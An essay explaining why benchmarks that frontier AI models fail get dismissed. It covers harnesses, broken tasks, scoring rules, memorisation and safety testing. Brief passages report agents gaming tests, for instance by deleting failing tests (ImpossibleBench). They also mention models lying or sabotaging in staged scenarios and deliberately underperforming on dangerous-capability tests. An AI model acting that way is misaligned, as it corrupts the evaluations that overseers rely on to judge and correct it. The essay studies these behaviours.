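# Why AI benchmarks that the leading models fail are often dismissed, and what hard benchmarks are for

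## What a benchmark is, and four reasons why a model can score near zero

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI models or track their progress. Ruder's *Challenges and Opportunities in NLP Benchmarking* traces the word to surveying, where surveyors cut horizontal marks into stone structures to support a levelling rod. The word later came to mean any standard point of reference. Some AI benchmarks are collections of exam questions. In others, the model works as an agent, using tools such as a code editor or a web browser over many steps.

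Occasionally, all the frontier models (the most capable AI models available at the time) score close to zero on a new benchmark. Some people conclude that the models lack an ability, while others think the test is broken, unfair or not ready. Both can be right about the same benchmark, because a score depends on several things besides the model.

### How a benchmark works

GPQA Diamond is one of the simpler benchmarks. Each of its 198 tasks is a multiple-choice question in biology, physics or chemistry with four options. The answer key lists the correct option for each question. A short program finds the answer letter in the model's reply and compares it with the key. The headline number is the percentage of questions the model got right.

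SWE-bench Verified is more complicated. Its 500 tasks come from problems that users reported in public software projects, and the model has to change the project's code to fix them. Many different changes could fix the same problem, so the answer key is a set of automatic tests. A solution passes if the tests that used to fail now succeed and the tests that already succeeded still do.

A language model only produces text, so during a test it needs a harness to open files and run programs. The harness is the software around the model that supplies its prompt, tools, and memory, and limits its time and steps. It sends the model the task description. If the model's reply contains a request to run code, the harness runs the code, adds the result to the model's input, and calls the model again. This repeats until the model reports that it has finished or reaches a limit. The scoring program then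 marks the work.

Evaluators can put more or less effort into elicitation, which means getting a model's best performance out of it, for instance by rewording instructions or allowing more time to reason. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of ten government members, warns that scores can be too low or too high. With too little elicitation, evaluators miss abilities that the model does not show under default settings. If they tune the settings on the same tasks whose results they report, they inflate the score.

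A human baseline helps show whether 30% is a good score. It is the measured performance of people on the same tasks under stated conditions, and the conditions matter a great deal. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, crowd workers without special training got 34.5% right, while the benchmark's creators estimated expert accuracy at about 89.8%, according to Wolfe's *The Anatomy of an LLM Benchmark*. On the main version of GPQA, experts in the relevant field scored 65%. Skilled people from other fields scored 34%, even though they could use the web and spent more than half an hour per question on average.

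A benchmark's floor is the range of scores so low that differences between models hardly show. Saturation is when the best models score so high that the benchmark no longer separates them. Headroom is the distance between the best current score and the highest achievable score, which may be less than 100%. An audit that Wolfe describes estimated that 6.49% of MMLU questions contain errors, so even a model that knew every subject perfectly would lose marks wherever the answer key was wrong.

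### What a score belongs to

A benchmark score depends on the model, the harness, the tasks and the scoring rule, though people usually quote it as a fact about the model alone.

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu et al., 2026) collects examples in which only the harness changed. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, a coding agent from the model's developer, Anthropic. The six leading models scored between 41.0% and 45.9% in the standard harness, so changing the harness moved one model's score by about twice the gap between the highest and lowest of the six. On SWE-bench Verified, the research group Epoch AI found differences between harnesses of up to 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 points for Kimi K2 Thinking.

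It is less clear how general this is. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) compared three models in three harnesses each, on long AI research tasks. Changing the harness moved each model's best score from three runs by at most 0.035 and never changed the models' ranking. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) adds that most comparisons rest on single runs, so some of the reported differences may be no larger than the variation between reruns. But it also cites a harness that scored 19.1% when its builders connected it to the benchmark with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with the full one, a difference far too large for rerun variation to explain. I don't think these results show that every harness is decisive.

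 Two well-made harnesses may give much the same result, while a badly connected one can cost a model most of its score.

### Four explanations of a failed task

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) sets two conditions for a sound test of agents. A model should succeed at a task if and only if it has the ability being tested, and it should be marked correct if and only if it succeeded. If both conditions always held, every failure would mean the model lacked the ability. They often don't, so a failure has four possible explanations.

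The model may lack the ability. The best evidence for this comes from changing one factor at a time, such as the computing budget or the model. On HealthBench, a healthcare benchmark, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that every model stopped improving within its usual budget, so a shortage of computing power does not explain the marks they still missed. On CORE-Bench Hard, where agents try to reproduce the results of scientific papers, the leaderboard page *Claude Code* lists Claude Sonnet 4 at 46.67% and the later Claude Opus 4.5 at 77.78%. The tasks and the harness were the same, so the difference most likely comes from the models.

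The task may also be impossible to pass as written, or its answer key may be wrong. For OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, engineers examined 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs. They found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of these tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required particular details of the code and so rejected many correct solutions. These percentages do not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that o3 struggled with. The faulty tasks they found make up about 82 of the benchmark's 500. But as better models solve the sound tasks, faulty ones become a larger share of the remaining failures. OpenAI later audited SWE-bench Pro, and *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken.

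Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* says that when a frontier model fails a task in every one of many attempts, this is "most often a signal of a broken task, not an incapable agent". That advice is for teams testing their own products, who mostly choose tasks they expect an agent to manage. It applies less to a benchmark whose makers looked for tasks that models cannot do. Anthropic also recommends writing a reference solution that passes every check, which is useful in both cases because it proves that the task can be done.

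Sometimes the model could have done the task but had too few tools or too little time. Evaluators often limit a run by the number of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that about 8% of the tasks in a set of cybersecurity exercises were solved only when the budget was at least 10 million tokens. No model used fewer than 30 million tokens to complete a longer exercise, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. A fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first, and hard benchmarks tend to have long tasks. If scores are still rising when the budget runs out, the result is a lower bound on what the model can do.

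Finally, the scoring rule can hide partial success. Under all-or-nothing scoring, a task earns credit only if the work passes every check. The data company Snorkel AI publishes a leaderboard for a coding benchmark with 196 checkpoints, at each of which the model has to extend its own earlier program. In one run, GPT-6 Astra passed 32 checkpoints (16.33%) under the strict rule. It passed 136 (69.39%) under the core rule, which Orlanski, who has published results on the benchmark, defines as passing just the core tests. The rule can also change how models rank. Opus 5.5 was behind GPT-6 Astra on the strict score but ahead on the core one. Strict scoring can be reasonable, since a program that fails one essential check may be useless to its buyer, but a strict score of 16% is weak evidence that a model cannot program.

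### An invented test with ten tasks

Suppose that a benchmark consists of ten small programming tasks. The harness gives the model an editor, a way to run code, and at most 100 steps per task. Each task has 20 automatic checks, and scoring is all-or-nothing. A model takes the test with these results:

| Tasks | What happened | Checks passed, per task | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The program is correct | 20 of 20 | None needed: the model passed |
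| 2, 3, 4 | The program uses a wrong method, and extra steps do not help | 4 of 20 | The model lacks the ability |
| 5, 6 | The program is correct, but the checks look for a file name that the description never gives | 0 of 20 | The task is faulty |
| 7, 8 | The run ends at step 100 with the program unfinished; given 400 steps, the model completes it correctly | 0 of 20 | Too little time |
| 9, 10 | The program works except in one rare case | 19 of 20 | The scoring rule hides partial success |

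The headline number is 10%. If the benchmark's makers add the missing file names, tasks 5 and 6 pass and the score rises to 30%. With a limit of 400 steps it reaches 50%. If each task then earns credit for the share of checks passed, the total is 5 full marks, plus 2 × 0.95, plus 3 × 0.20, which makes 7.5 out of 10, or 75%. The model is the same throughout. (The last step is also the most debatable, because it pays something for tasks 2 to 4, which the model cannot do.)

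A weaker model might pass task 1 and fail the other nine for lack of ability, passing 4 of the 20 checks on each. It would also score 10%, and after the same repairs it would score 28%. Anyone who saw only the two original scores would think the models were equal, and couldn't tell that six of the first model's nine failures had nothing to do with a wrong method. That information is in the second column of the table, and to fill it in, someone has to read the records of the runs, inspect the checks and try a higher limit.

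Something similar happened with CORE-Bench in late 2025. The leaderboard page *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* lists that model at 42.22% in CORE-Agent, the harness used by the leaderboard's team at Princeton. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, then tried the model in Claude Code and checked the scoring. According to Anthropic, the scoring program had rejected "96.12" because the answer key had "96.124991…", some task descriptions were ambiguous, and some tasks had random results that no one could reproduce exactly. With the new harness and the corrections, the same model scored 95%. Anthropic had an interest in a higher score, but the Princeton team spent three days checking the result and accepted it in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*.

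### The usual life of a benchmark, and the dispute

Most successful benchmarks start with low scores, which climb until the benchmark is saturated and then retired or replaced. BIG-Bench is a collection of 204 tasks by several hundred researchers. At launch, every model scored well below the human baseline, but less than a year later, according to Wolfe, models had passed the average human score on most of the tasks. Researchers collected 23 of the harder tasks into BIG-Bench Hard, which models had also saturated by early 2025, and BIG-Bench Extra Hard replaced it. Scores have climbed faster over the decades. Ruder notes that systems needed more than 15 years to beat people on some classic tests of handwriting and speech recognition, but only about one year on two later language benchmarks. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) found high or very high saturation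 in 29 of the 60 benchmarks it examined.

A new benchmark can look the same as a broken one, because all models score near zero on both. Akhtar and colleagues use the word stagnation when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable but not near the ceiling. They list model limitations, noise, an insensitive test and faults in the benchmark as possible causes, and the scores don't show which one applies. People have argued about what near-zero scores show about the models and the test in the case of ProgramBench, a programming benchmark whose critics doubt that its tasks can be done, and ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive games where the dispute is about the harness and scoring.

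There are three main positions on benchmarks that the leading models fail. The first is that people should set such a benchmark aside until its makers have shown that it is sound. The second is that these benchmarks are the ones most worth building, because they leave room to measure progress. The third is that benchmark makers should choose tasks for what they measure and not aim for a low score at launch.

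## The case for setting aside a benchmark that every model fails

How people set a benchmark aside depends on what they use it for. Commentators publicly argue that the test is unsound. People who combine many benchmarks into one ranking can leave it out, and a developer can run it without publishing the result.

### How people dismiss a benchmark

When every frontier model failed ProgramBench in 2026, *Is ProgramBench Impossible?* called it refreshing to see top models do badly, but added that the benchmark had one big problem: "it's impossible!" eWeek's *Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test* reported that every frontier model had scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3, but also noted that not everyone considers the test fair, because its scoring heavily penalises extra steps.

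No model reached 10% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 3,000 expert-level questions, when it launched in early 2025. According to The Decoder's *Frontier models fail hard at "Humanity's Last Exam"*, the AI expert Niels Rogge suggested that memorising obscure facts is less valuable than developing practical abilities. A critic who holds this view can accept that every question is sound and still think the score unimportant.

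People who combine many benchmarks into one ranking can exclude any benchmark on which every model gets the same score, because it doesn't affect the order. *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026), which compares models across a large table of scores, filters out such benchmarks in one of its experiments. A ranking that excludes a benchmark every model fails can still list it separately, so readers see the zeros.

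Developers have the most freedom, since they know their results before they decide what to publish. *GardenBench* (2026) summarises earlier research which found that developers often publish their own evaluations selectively, and that outside researchers have sometimes measured lower scores than the developers reported. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) gives two cases. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said that Meta's Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. OpenAI advertised its o3 model with a score on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark it had funded, and kept the funding secret until it announced the model. Neither case involves a developer hiding a near-zero score, which is the hardest form of dismissal to document because unpublished results leave little trace.

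On safety tests, a low score can be bad or good news for the developer. If a model lies or sabotages its work in a staged scenario, people can call the scenario contrived and doubt that the model would do the same in ordinary use. That doubt is reasonable, but it applies just as much when the model behaves well. On a test of dangerous knowledge, a low score is reassuring, and the developer may accept it too easily. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) used a reporting checklist called STREAM to compare developers' reports on chemical and biological tests. The reports varied considerably, and many gave some basic information about how testers tried to draw out the model's abilities, but readers may need more detail to judge whether a better-tailored attempt would have given a different result.

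### Five arguments for setting a failed benchmark aside

**A benchmark on which every model scores zero can't help anyone choose between them.** Saturated benchmarks often have the same problem, as Akhtar and colleagues warn, so anyone who drops a benchmark for this reason should drop those saturated ones too. The next model may score above zero, so there is reason to keep running the benchmark even while it can't rank current models.

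**Researchers cannot use a score that never moves to improve a model.** In *Successful language model evals*, Jason Wei, one of the creators of BIG-Bench Hard, describes benchmarks as incentives for researchers and complains about small benchmarks whose scores swing wildly over the course of a model's training. A score that stays at zero is no more useful, because a change that helps a little gives the same result as one that does nothing. Partial scores, such as the share of checks a model passes, can fix this because they may rise for months while the all-or-nothing score stays at zero.

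**A test that no person has passed may be impossible to pass.** In the discussion of the ProgramBench post, one reader asked how humans do on the benchmark, and argued that if they also score zero, a model's zero is not much of a signal. Often nobody knows how humans would do, because no person has tried. A missing human baseline is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't show that the tasks are impossible, and a reference solution would show that they can be done. The argument doesn't apply to ARC-AGI-3, where human testers solved every environment, according to eWeek.

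**Hard tasks are harder to mark correctly.** Fewer people can write the answers, and fewer still can check them. Wei warns that a researcher who looks into a supposed mistake and disagrees with the grading may immediately dismiss the whole benchmark. In 2024 he described why he had stopped using Natural Questions, a collection of questions that people had typed into Google, with answers from Wikipedia. He had used it for a long time, but GPT-4 became so good that when its answer differed from the key, the key was more likely to be wrong.

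Wei's reason does not easily apply to a benchmark that every model fails. If a model gets nearly every task wrong, faulty answers in the key can explain most of its failures only if they make up more than about half of the key. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken, and even that share would leave most of the failures behind a near-zero score unexplained.

**A model that fails an exam may still be able to do useful work.** Kevin Zhou of the University of California, Berkeley, told the New York Times, as quoted by The Decoder, that there is "a big gulf" between taking an exam and being a practising physicist. He thought that even an AI that could answer the questions in Humanity's Last Exam might not be ready to help in research. Zhou was talking about models that pass, so excusing a model that fails also requires assuming that it could do the research without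 being able to answer the questions. This is plausible if the questions it misses depend on obscure facts that a physicist would look up, but less so if they depend on calculations that physicists do every week.

Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, would rather test how well an AI system could work as an intern. Wei makes a similar criticism of his own benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard. Its tasks included recommending films and closing brackets, which were difficult for models at the time, but a good score didn't support any substantial conclusion about a model's intelligence.

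These arguments justify different responses. A tie among models is a reason to leave a benchmark out of a ranking for now, and doubts about its tasks or answer key are a reason to inspect them. Only irrelevance is a reason to drop a benchmark for good, however well or badly models score on it.

### The charge of a double standard

The main objection to setting aside benchmarks that models fail is that people rarely treat the ones models pass the same way. If people look for faults in a test after a low score but simply announce a high one, they will find faults mainly in the tests that models fail, however many the other tests contain.

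MMLU is a good example of a flawed benchmark that developers have kept using. In December 2023 Google's chief executive announced that a version of Gemini had scored 90.0% on it and was the first model to outperform human experts. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg soon mentioned a score of about 82 for Llama. The Markup's *Everyone Is Judging AI by These Tests* (2024) reported these claims alongside the view of Maarten Sap, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, that the benchmarks are "pretty fundamentally broken". *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) tabulates 11 commercial model releases from April 2025 to March 2026. At least eight included scores on MMLU or its successor, MMLU-Pro, despite the known errors in MMLU's questions. Comparison with older models is a legitimate reason to keep an old benchmark, but few people would accept it as a reason to keep a faulty test on which models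 scored 2%.

It is harder to establish whether developers generally hide bad results. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) collected 49,865 model-benchmark pairs from the public record and found that 98.2% of them had results from only one party. The lack of a second result to compare with the first makes selective reporting easy, but it doesn't show how often it happens.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) tested more directly whether developers optimise for benchmarks or report them strategically. Its method estimates how capable each model is and how difficult each benchmark is, on a single scale. The researchers separated the benchmarks for which at least one frontier lab had publicly reported a result from the rest, then estimated the models' capabilities from each group, using a shared benchmark to align the two scales. If labs favoured benchmarks on which their models did unusually well,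 the models should look more capable in the first group. The researchers compared the gap between the two estimates with the gaps from random splits, and found no statistically significant evidence of either practice.

This is evidence against a large, general effect, but the test is crude, because a single report from one lab puts a benchmark in the first group even if every other lab ran it and didn't report a score. *Balance of Benchmarks* simulated selective reporting by hiding known scores from a table and checking how well the rest predicted the models' order on held-out benchmarks. With a quarter of the scores left, the correlation was 0.17 if the hidden scores were chosen at random and 0.11 if high scores were more likely to stay visible. The models' places in the ranking shifted by an average of 3.7 in the first case and 5.0 in the second. Selective reporting could therefore distort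 a comparison noticeably, but the simulation cannot show whether it has, because the scores that developers actually left out are still unknown.

There is better evidence that researchers also audit benchmarks that models pass. Stanford HAI's *Squashing 'Fantastic Bugs'* (2025) reports that a Stanford team examined widely used benchmarks and concluded that about 5% could have serious flaws. Wei's story also concerns a test he had trusted for years. So the charge is wrong if it means that nobody looks for faults in established benchmarks.

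Benchmark auditors often start with the tasks that models fail, as OpenAI did with SWE-bench Verified and Carlini with CORE-Bench. This is an efficient way to find faults, but auditors who read only the failures will find correct answers marked wrong and never wrong answers marked correct, so their corrections can only raise the score.

*ImpossibleBench* takes programming tasks from existing benchmarks and makes the instructions contradict the automatic tests. An agent that follows the instructions must fail, so a pass means that it took a shortcut, such as deleting a failing test. In an ordinary benchmark, the same shortcut would look like a success, and nobody would have a reason to check how the agent passed.

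*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) reports how models' average scores changed when tasks flagged by its audit were removed. The averages rose on all five of the audited benchmarks that had public scores for individual tasks, including SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. On DABstep, a data analysis benchmark, the gain was about 13 percentage points when the researchers removed tasks with minor faults as well as major ones. Developers use several of these benchmarks to advertise their models, so they too could benefit from an audit. The result also suggests that faulty tasks lower models' scores more than they raise them, which partly justifies starting an audit with the tasks that models fail.

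People do apply a double standard in how they use MMLU and in which tasks they inspect, but the evidence that developers systematically hide bad scores is weak. The double standard is also a weak argument against any particular criticism, because a critic who looked for faults only after a favourite model did badly may still have found real ones.

### When the failure makes the headlines first

Defenders of setting tests aside can also reply that the bias runs in both directions. A story in which every model fails appeals to the press and can spread widely before anyone has checked the test. This happened in June 2025 with *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper from Apple (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). It tested reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer, on four kinds of puzzle. The paper says its main aim was not to propose a new benchmark,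 but the setup was much like one, with fixed tasks, automatic marking and scores that fell to zero.

The dispute centered on two of the puzzles. In Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 8 disks need 255. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. The researchers made each puzzle harder by adding disks or pairs. They ran each model 25 times at each size, with up to 64,000 tokens per attempt for the main models, and a simulator checked every move.

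Beyond a certain puzzle size, all the models' scores dropped to about zero, which the paper calls a "complete accuracy collapse". Near that point, the models began to use fewer tokens, although they had plenty left. Giving them the algorithm for Tower of Hanoi did not help. The Guardian and the Wall Street Journal covered the paper, and some critics of language models took it as proof that the models cannot reason.

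A few days later, Lawsen (2025) pointed out in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that some of the River Crossing puzzles have no solution. Apple's team had used a three-person boat for all the larger puzzles, and such a boat can get five pairs across but not six, so the models had scored zero on impossible puzzles. Lawrence Chan made the same point in *Beware General Claims about Generalizable Reasoning* (2025) after reproducing part of the study.

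People then shared the rebuttal as carelessly as they had shared the original. Lawsen had written it largely with the AI model Claude Opus, and The Decoder reports that he meant it as a joke and that it was full of errors. Kellogg (2025) quotes Lawsen as saying he had intended "obvious satire" and realised he had messed up when people took it seriously. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, called it an "error-ridden joke" in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper* and maintained that Apple's paper still looked basically correct. But the rebuttal's point about the boat was true.

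Lawsen's explanation for Tower of Hanoi, that the models ran into limits on the length of their output, was much weaker. By his own corrected estimate, each move takes about 10 tokens, so the 255 moves for 8 disks take roughly 2,550 of the 64,000 available. The limit would matter only from about 12 or 13 disks, but most models had collapsed before 9. Lawsen therefore suggested that the models choose to stop early. When he asked several of them for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, they nearly always wrote a correct one, though he ran too few trials for firm statistics.

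Chan saw something similar. From 9 disks upwards, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would write that the task needed too many tokens to do by hand, give the correct algorithm, and then produce a wrong list of moves without working it out. He considered this good judgement, and asked why anyone should test a model without the tools it ordinarily has. In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues answer that they wanted to study the reasoning itself, much as a teacher may ask students to integrate by hand although software could do it. Both positions make sense, but they concern different abilities. A model that cannot reliably carry out 255 steps without tools may still be very good at identifying tasks for which it should write a program.

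The revised version also drops River Crossing with six or more pairs and Tower of Hanoi with more than 12 disks. Its stated reason for the first change is that the larger boat these puzzles need "fundamentally changes the problem structure", which understates the problem, because the puzzles had no solution without one. The Apple team has a good defence of the remaining results. The models mostly failed River Crossing from three pairs onwards, where a solution exists and takes only 11 moves. In Tower of Hanoi with 8 disks, the first wrong move typically came at around move 40, long before the answer reached any length limit. The team also removed the randomness from how DeepSeek-R1 chooses its next token, to test whether chance errors in a long answer caused the failures, and the model still collapsed at 8 disks.

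Independent tests support parts of both accounts. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated the two puzzles with another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, using only solvable River Crossing puzzles. The model reliably took 100 pairs across in a boat with four places. It did worst with four or five pairs and three places, where very few sequences of moves work, so the number of pairs had been a poor measure of difficulty. In Tower of Hanoi, the researchers asked for only a few moves at a time to avoid long answers, but the model's success rate still fell sharply at around 8 disks. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) likewise found that no answer was cut off under its limit of 30,000 tokens, and concluded that token limits were not the main cause of failure.

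The zeros in River Crossing thus had at least two causes. The puzzle was impossible with six or more pairs, but the models of early 2025 also failed the versions with three to five pairs, which can be solved. Discarding the whole set because of the impossible puzzles would have lost that result. Separating the two groups in advance would have been easy. Six actors, six agents and a boat can be on the two banks in only 2¹³, or 8,192, ways, so a simple search program could have shown in under a second that the six-pair puzzle has no solution.

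## The case for building benchmarks that models fail

Most people who build hard benchmarks would agree that someone should first check for impossible tasks. But unlike the critics, they think the sound tasks that every model fails are the ones most worth collecting. Their reasons depend on what the benchmark is for, and a test that suits one purpose can be wrong for another.

### Room for later models to improve

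A benchmark takes months to build, and models may saturate it soon afterwards. Wei gives the example of GLUE and SuperGLUE, two collections of language tasks. Models saturated them so quickly that researchers found it hard to show big gains, and people stopped using them.

Ofir Press, who helped create SWE-bench and ProgramBench, takes this concern furthest. Oliver Chen, in *State of Benchmarks*, quotes a guide in which Press tells benchmark makers to imagine systems scoring "-200% at launch", on questions so hard that models could become three times better and still get zero. Real scores can't go below zero, so the negative figure expresses how far models are from solving any of the questions. Every model can score zero on a benchmark whether the first passes are one model release or several years away, and Press wants benchmarks for which they are years away.

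As critics point out, a score stuck at zero hides progress, and partial scores only partly solve this problem. In *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026), an agent receives a working program and its documentation, but not its source code, and has to write a program that behaves the same way. None of the nine models tested passed every check on any of the 200 tasks. The best three models passed at least 95% of the checks on 3.0%, 2.5% and 1.6% of tasks, while the other six did so on none. The researchers warn that the share of checks passed is only good for comparing models, because one failed check can come from a fundamental flaw in the program.

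Another way to get headroom is to include tasks of very different sizes. Tom Adamczewski, an engineer at Epoch AI, did this in MirrorCode, a benchmark built with METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents. Its tasks resemble ProgramBench's and range from simple utilities to programs of about 100,000 lines. He thinks the same set-up could extend to the largest software projects ever written. Weak models can score above zero on the small programs, and the large ones should stay unsolved for longer. Even so, models could already do many of the early tasks before he released the benchmark.

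Some benchmarks have no maximum score. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) recommends optimisation tasks, such as AlgoTune, which measures how much an AI system can speed up numerical programs. A model that matches the best human result can still score higher, so the benchmark remains useful after models overtake people.

### A target for researchers

In 2024 Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, compared his favourite benchmarks to unit tests, which are short pieces of code that each check one part of a program. Programmers sometimes write the test before the part exists, watch it fail, and then work until it passes. Konwinski similarly wanted AI benchmarks that the best systems would fail "miserably", so that researchers would work on the missing skills. He thought popular benchmarks instead rewarded small gains on tasks models already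 did very well, such as summarising text. His example of a better benchmark was SWE-bench, on which the leading system then scored 12.5%.

When an agent fails a task that takes hundreds of steps, it could have gone wrong almost anywhere, so researchers have to read the records of the runs to find out what to improve. Yang and colleagues did this for ProgramBench and found that GPT 5.4 used a median of 17 commands per task, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 used 868. In 39.5% of its runs, GPT 5.4 never changed a file after creating it. A developer who wanted to improve that model could start by training it to test and revise its work, which they could not have learned from the headline score of 0%.

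The Center for AI Safety's *Devising ML Metrics* opens with the claim that "metrics drive the ML field", and advises anyone who wants to popularise a new line of research to turn its goals into a benchmark. It lists several properties a benchmark needs, including low cost, resistance to gaming, and a realistic chance that new methods will improve on the best result. It treats them as factors to be multiplied together, so a serious weakness in one can ruin the benchmark.

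The last property conflicts with Press's advice, because on a benchmark at "-200%" even a very good idea would leave the score at zero. Models were already scoring above zero on Konwinski's own example when he praised it. A benchmark built to last may therefore need different tasks from one built to guide next year's work, or at least a range of difficulty wide enough to serve both purposes.

It is hard to tell how much benchmarks steer research. Vincent Chen (2026), in *The Art & Science of Benchmarking Agents*, points out that SWE-bench led to several successors, including versions for more programming languages and for tasks with images. He also argues that Terminal-Bench, which tests agents that work through a computer's command line, sped up the development of such agents. But Chen co-founded Snorkel AI, which funds open benchmarks, and AI companies had strong commercial reasons to build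 coding agents anyway. Still, the successors to SWE-bench show that other researchers found it useful.

### Tasks that people find easy

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI benchmarks, looks for tasks that people can do and models cannot. Chen explains that these tasks are appealing because if people can solve a task, the ability it needs certainly exists, and a model that fails has something definite left to acquire. When ARC-AGI-3 launched, human testers had solved the games that models failed.

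Measuring the gap between people and models requires a good human baseline, and some baselines rest on little data. Epoch AI's *SimpleBench* describes a benchmark of trick questions and everyday situations involving space, time or social cues. Its human baseline of 84% comes from nine people who answered some of the questions. With so few people, a gap of a few points between them and a model would mean little, but the much larger gaps when the benchmark was new were informative.

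Epoch AI found another gap at a staff retreat. The team laid out and labelled the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture, gave models the instruction manual, and asked at which step each part was first needed. The best models got about 40% right. The team had no proper human baseline, but informal trials suggested people could finish the task in well under half an hour.

Such gaps are not always important. Some models have advised people to walk to a nearby car wash to have their car cleaned, overlooking that the car has to be there too, but this mistake may have few consequences. Epoch AI suspects that models would catch most slips like this during longer work. The gaps are also closing. By May 2026 models had nearly reached the average human score on SimpleBench, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 that September. Benchmark makers who insist on tasks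 that people find easy will find fewer and fewer that models fail.

### Does a score near zero rule out memorised answers?

Some people consider SWE-bench and ProgramBench invalid because both use public code, which models have probably seen in training. Press (2026) replies that the models had not memorised the answers, because they scored about 0% at first. The best system in *ASAD* (2026) repaired 32.5% of the bugs in Defects4J, an established collection of software bugs. The paper similarly argues that a model that had memorised the solutions would have repaired nearly all of them.

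A model that has memorised part of an answer can still score zero, especially under all-or-nothing scoring, though Press is right that a model able to recite complete answers would not. A model that had memorised half of a program's source code would fail ProgramBench's strict rule, just like one that had memorised none of it.

Yang and colleagues looked for signs that models were recalling the original code. They made the models write each program in a different language, so that reciting the original would no longer work. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 passed a smaller share of checks, as expected if they had relied partly on memory, but all three GPT models improved and the others hardly changed. The rule also pushed models towards Python, which may suit some of them better, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of losing remembered code from the effect of switching languages.

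The evidence is clearer for SWE-bench Verified. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave four models a task's ID number and a small part of the problem description, but none of the project's code. They then revealed more of the description in stages, while human experts checked whether the models produced correct details they had not been given. For every model, the experts found clear evidence of leaked information on more than 65% of the tasks. On more than 18%, the model could recall parts of the actual fix or its tests.

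The researchers then disguised the projects by renaming files and functions, reordering the code, and rewriting parts of it without changing what it did. The models' success rates fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points. Disguised code might be harder to work with, so the team repeated the experiment with tasks created after the models' release. The models again needed more steps on the disguised versions, but their success rate stayed the same. Familiarity with the original projects therefore explains at least some of the models' success on the older tasks.

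Knowing a file's name is weaker evidence of memorisation than knowing the fix, because programmers follow common naming habits and a model that knows them can often guess the name. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites research in which models correctly named the relevant file in up to 76% of SWE-bench tasks, but also in up to 53% of tasks from projects outside SWE-bench.

Press's argument holds for complete answers and for the models tested at launch. It doesn't cover models trained later, when the tasks, solutions and discussions of both have been online for a year or two. By then some models will have begun to pass, so their solutions can be checked more directly for memorisation. *SWE Atlas* (2026) compares agents' successful solutions with the original programmers' code and finds them quite different. This suggests that the agents weren't simply copying, though *SWE Atlas* acknowledges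 that it doesn't rule out memorisation.

### Ruling out a dangerous ability

Developers and governments also use benchmarks to decide whether a model is safe to release, and here a low score can be the most useful result. The argument is that a model with a given dangerous ability would pass the test, so a model that fails does not have that ability. A pass doesn't rule out the ability, but it doesn't prove that the model is dangerous either, because a real attack may require other skills. A saturated test therefore can't rule out the ability in the leading models, since they all pass it.

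A safety test can also be too hard. Suppose a company worries that its model could break into business networks without human help. In one test, the model must exploit a known flaw in a single program. Any model capable of the full attack should be able to do this, so failure would give the company good reason to think its model incapable of the attack. In another test, the model must take over 40 computers without setting off an alarm. Real attackers might fail that test and still do a great deal of damage, so the model's failure would prove very little. A safety test should be hard enough that harmless models fail and easy enough that a dangerous one would pass, a much narrower target than "-200% at launch".

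The argument also fails if the model could pass but refuses the request, lacks the right tools or deliberately underperforms. This is why OpenAI turned off GPT-6 Astra's production safeguards for its main cybersecurity tests. With them on, a model that refused to write an attack would have looked the same as one that couldn't.

During 2026 models outgrew many of these tests. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* reported in July that unless someone built better tests, policymakers and security teams would have no clear way to predict what new models could do. David Slater, a co-founder of the security company Armadin, said his company had judged public cybersecurity benchmarks "totally saturated" by the end of 2025. He also complained that existing tests covered only the basics and were very far from measuring whether a model could do something dangerous in a real environment.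 The testing company Irregular had just released a benchmark with more realistic goals, such as reaching a restricted network.

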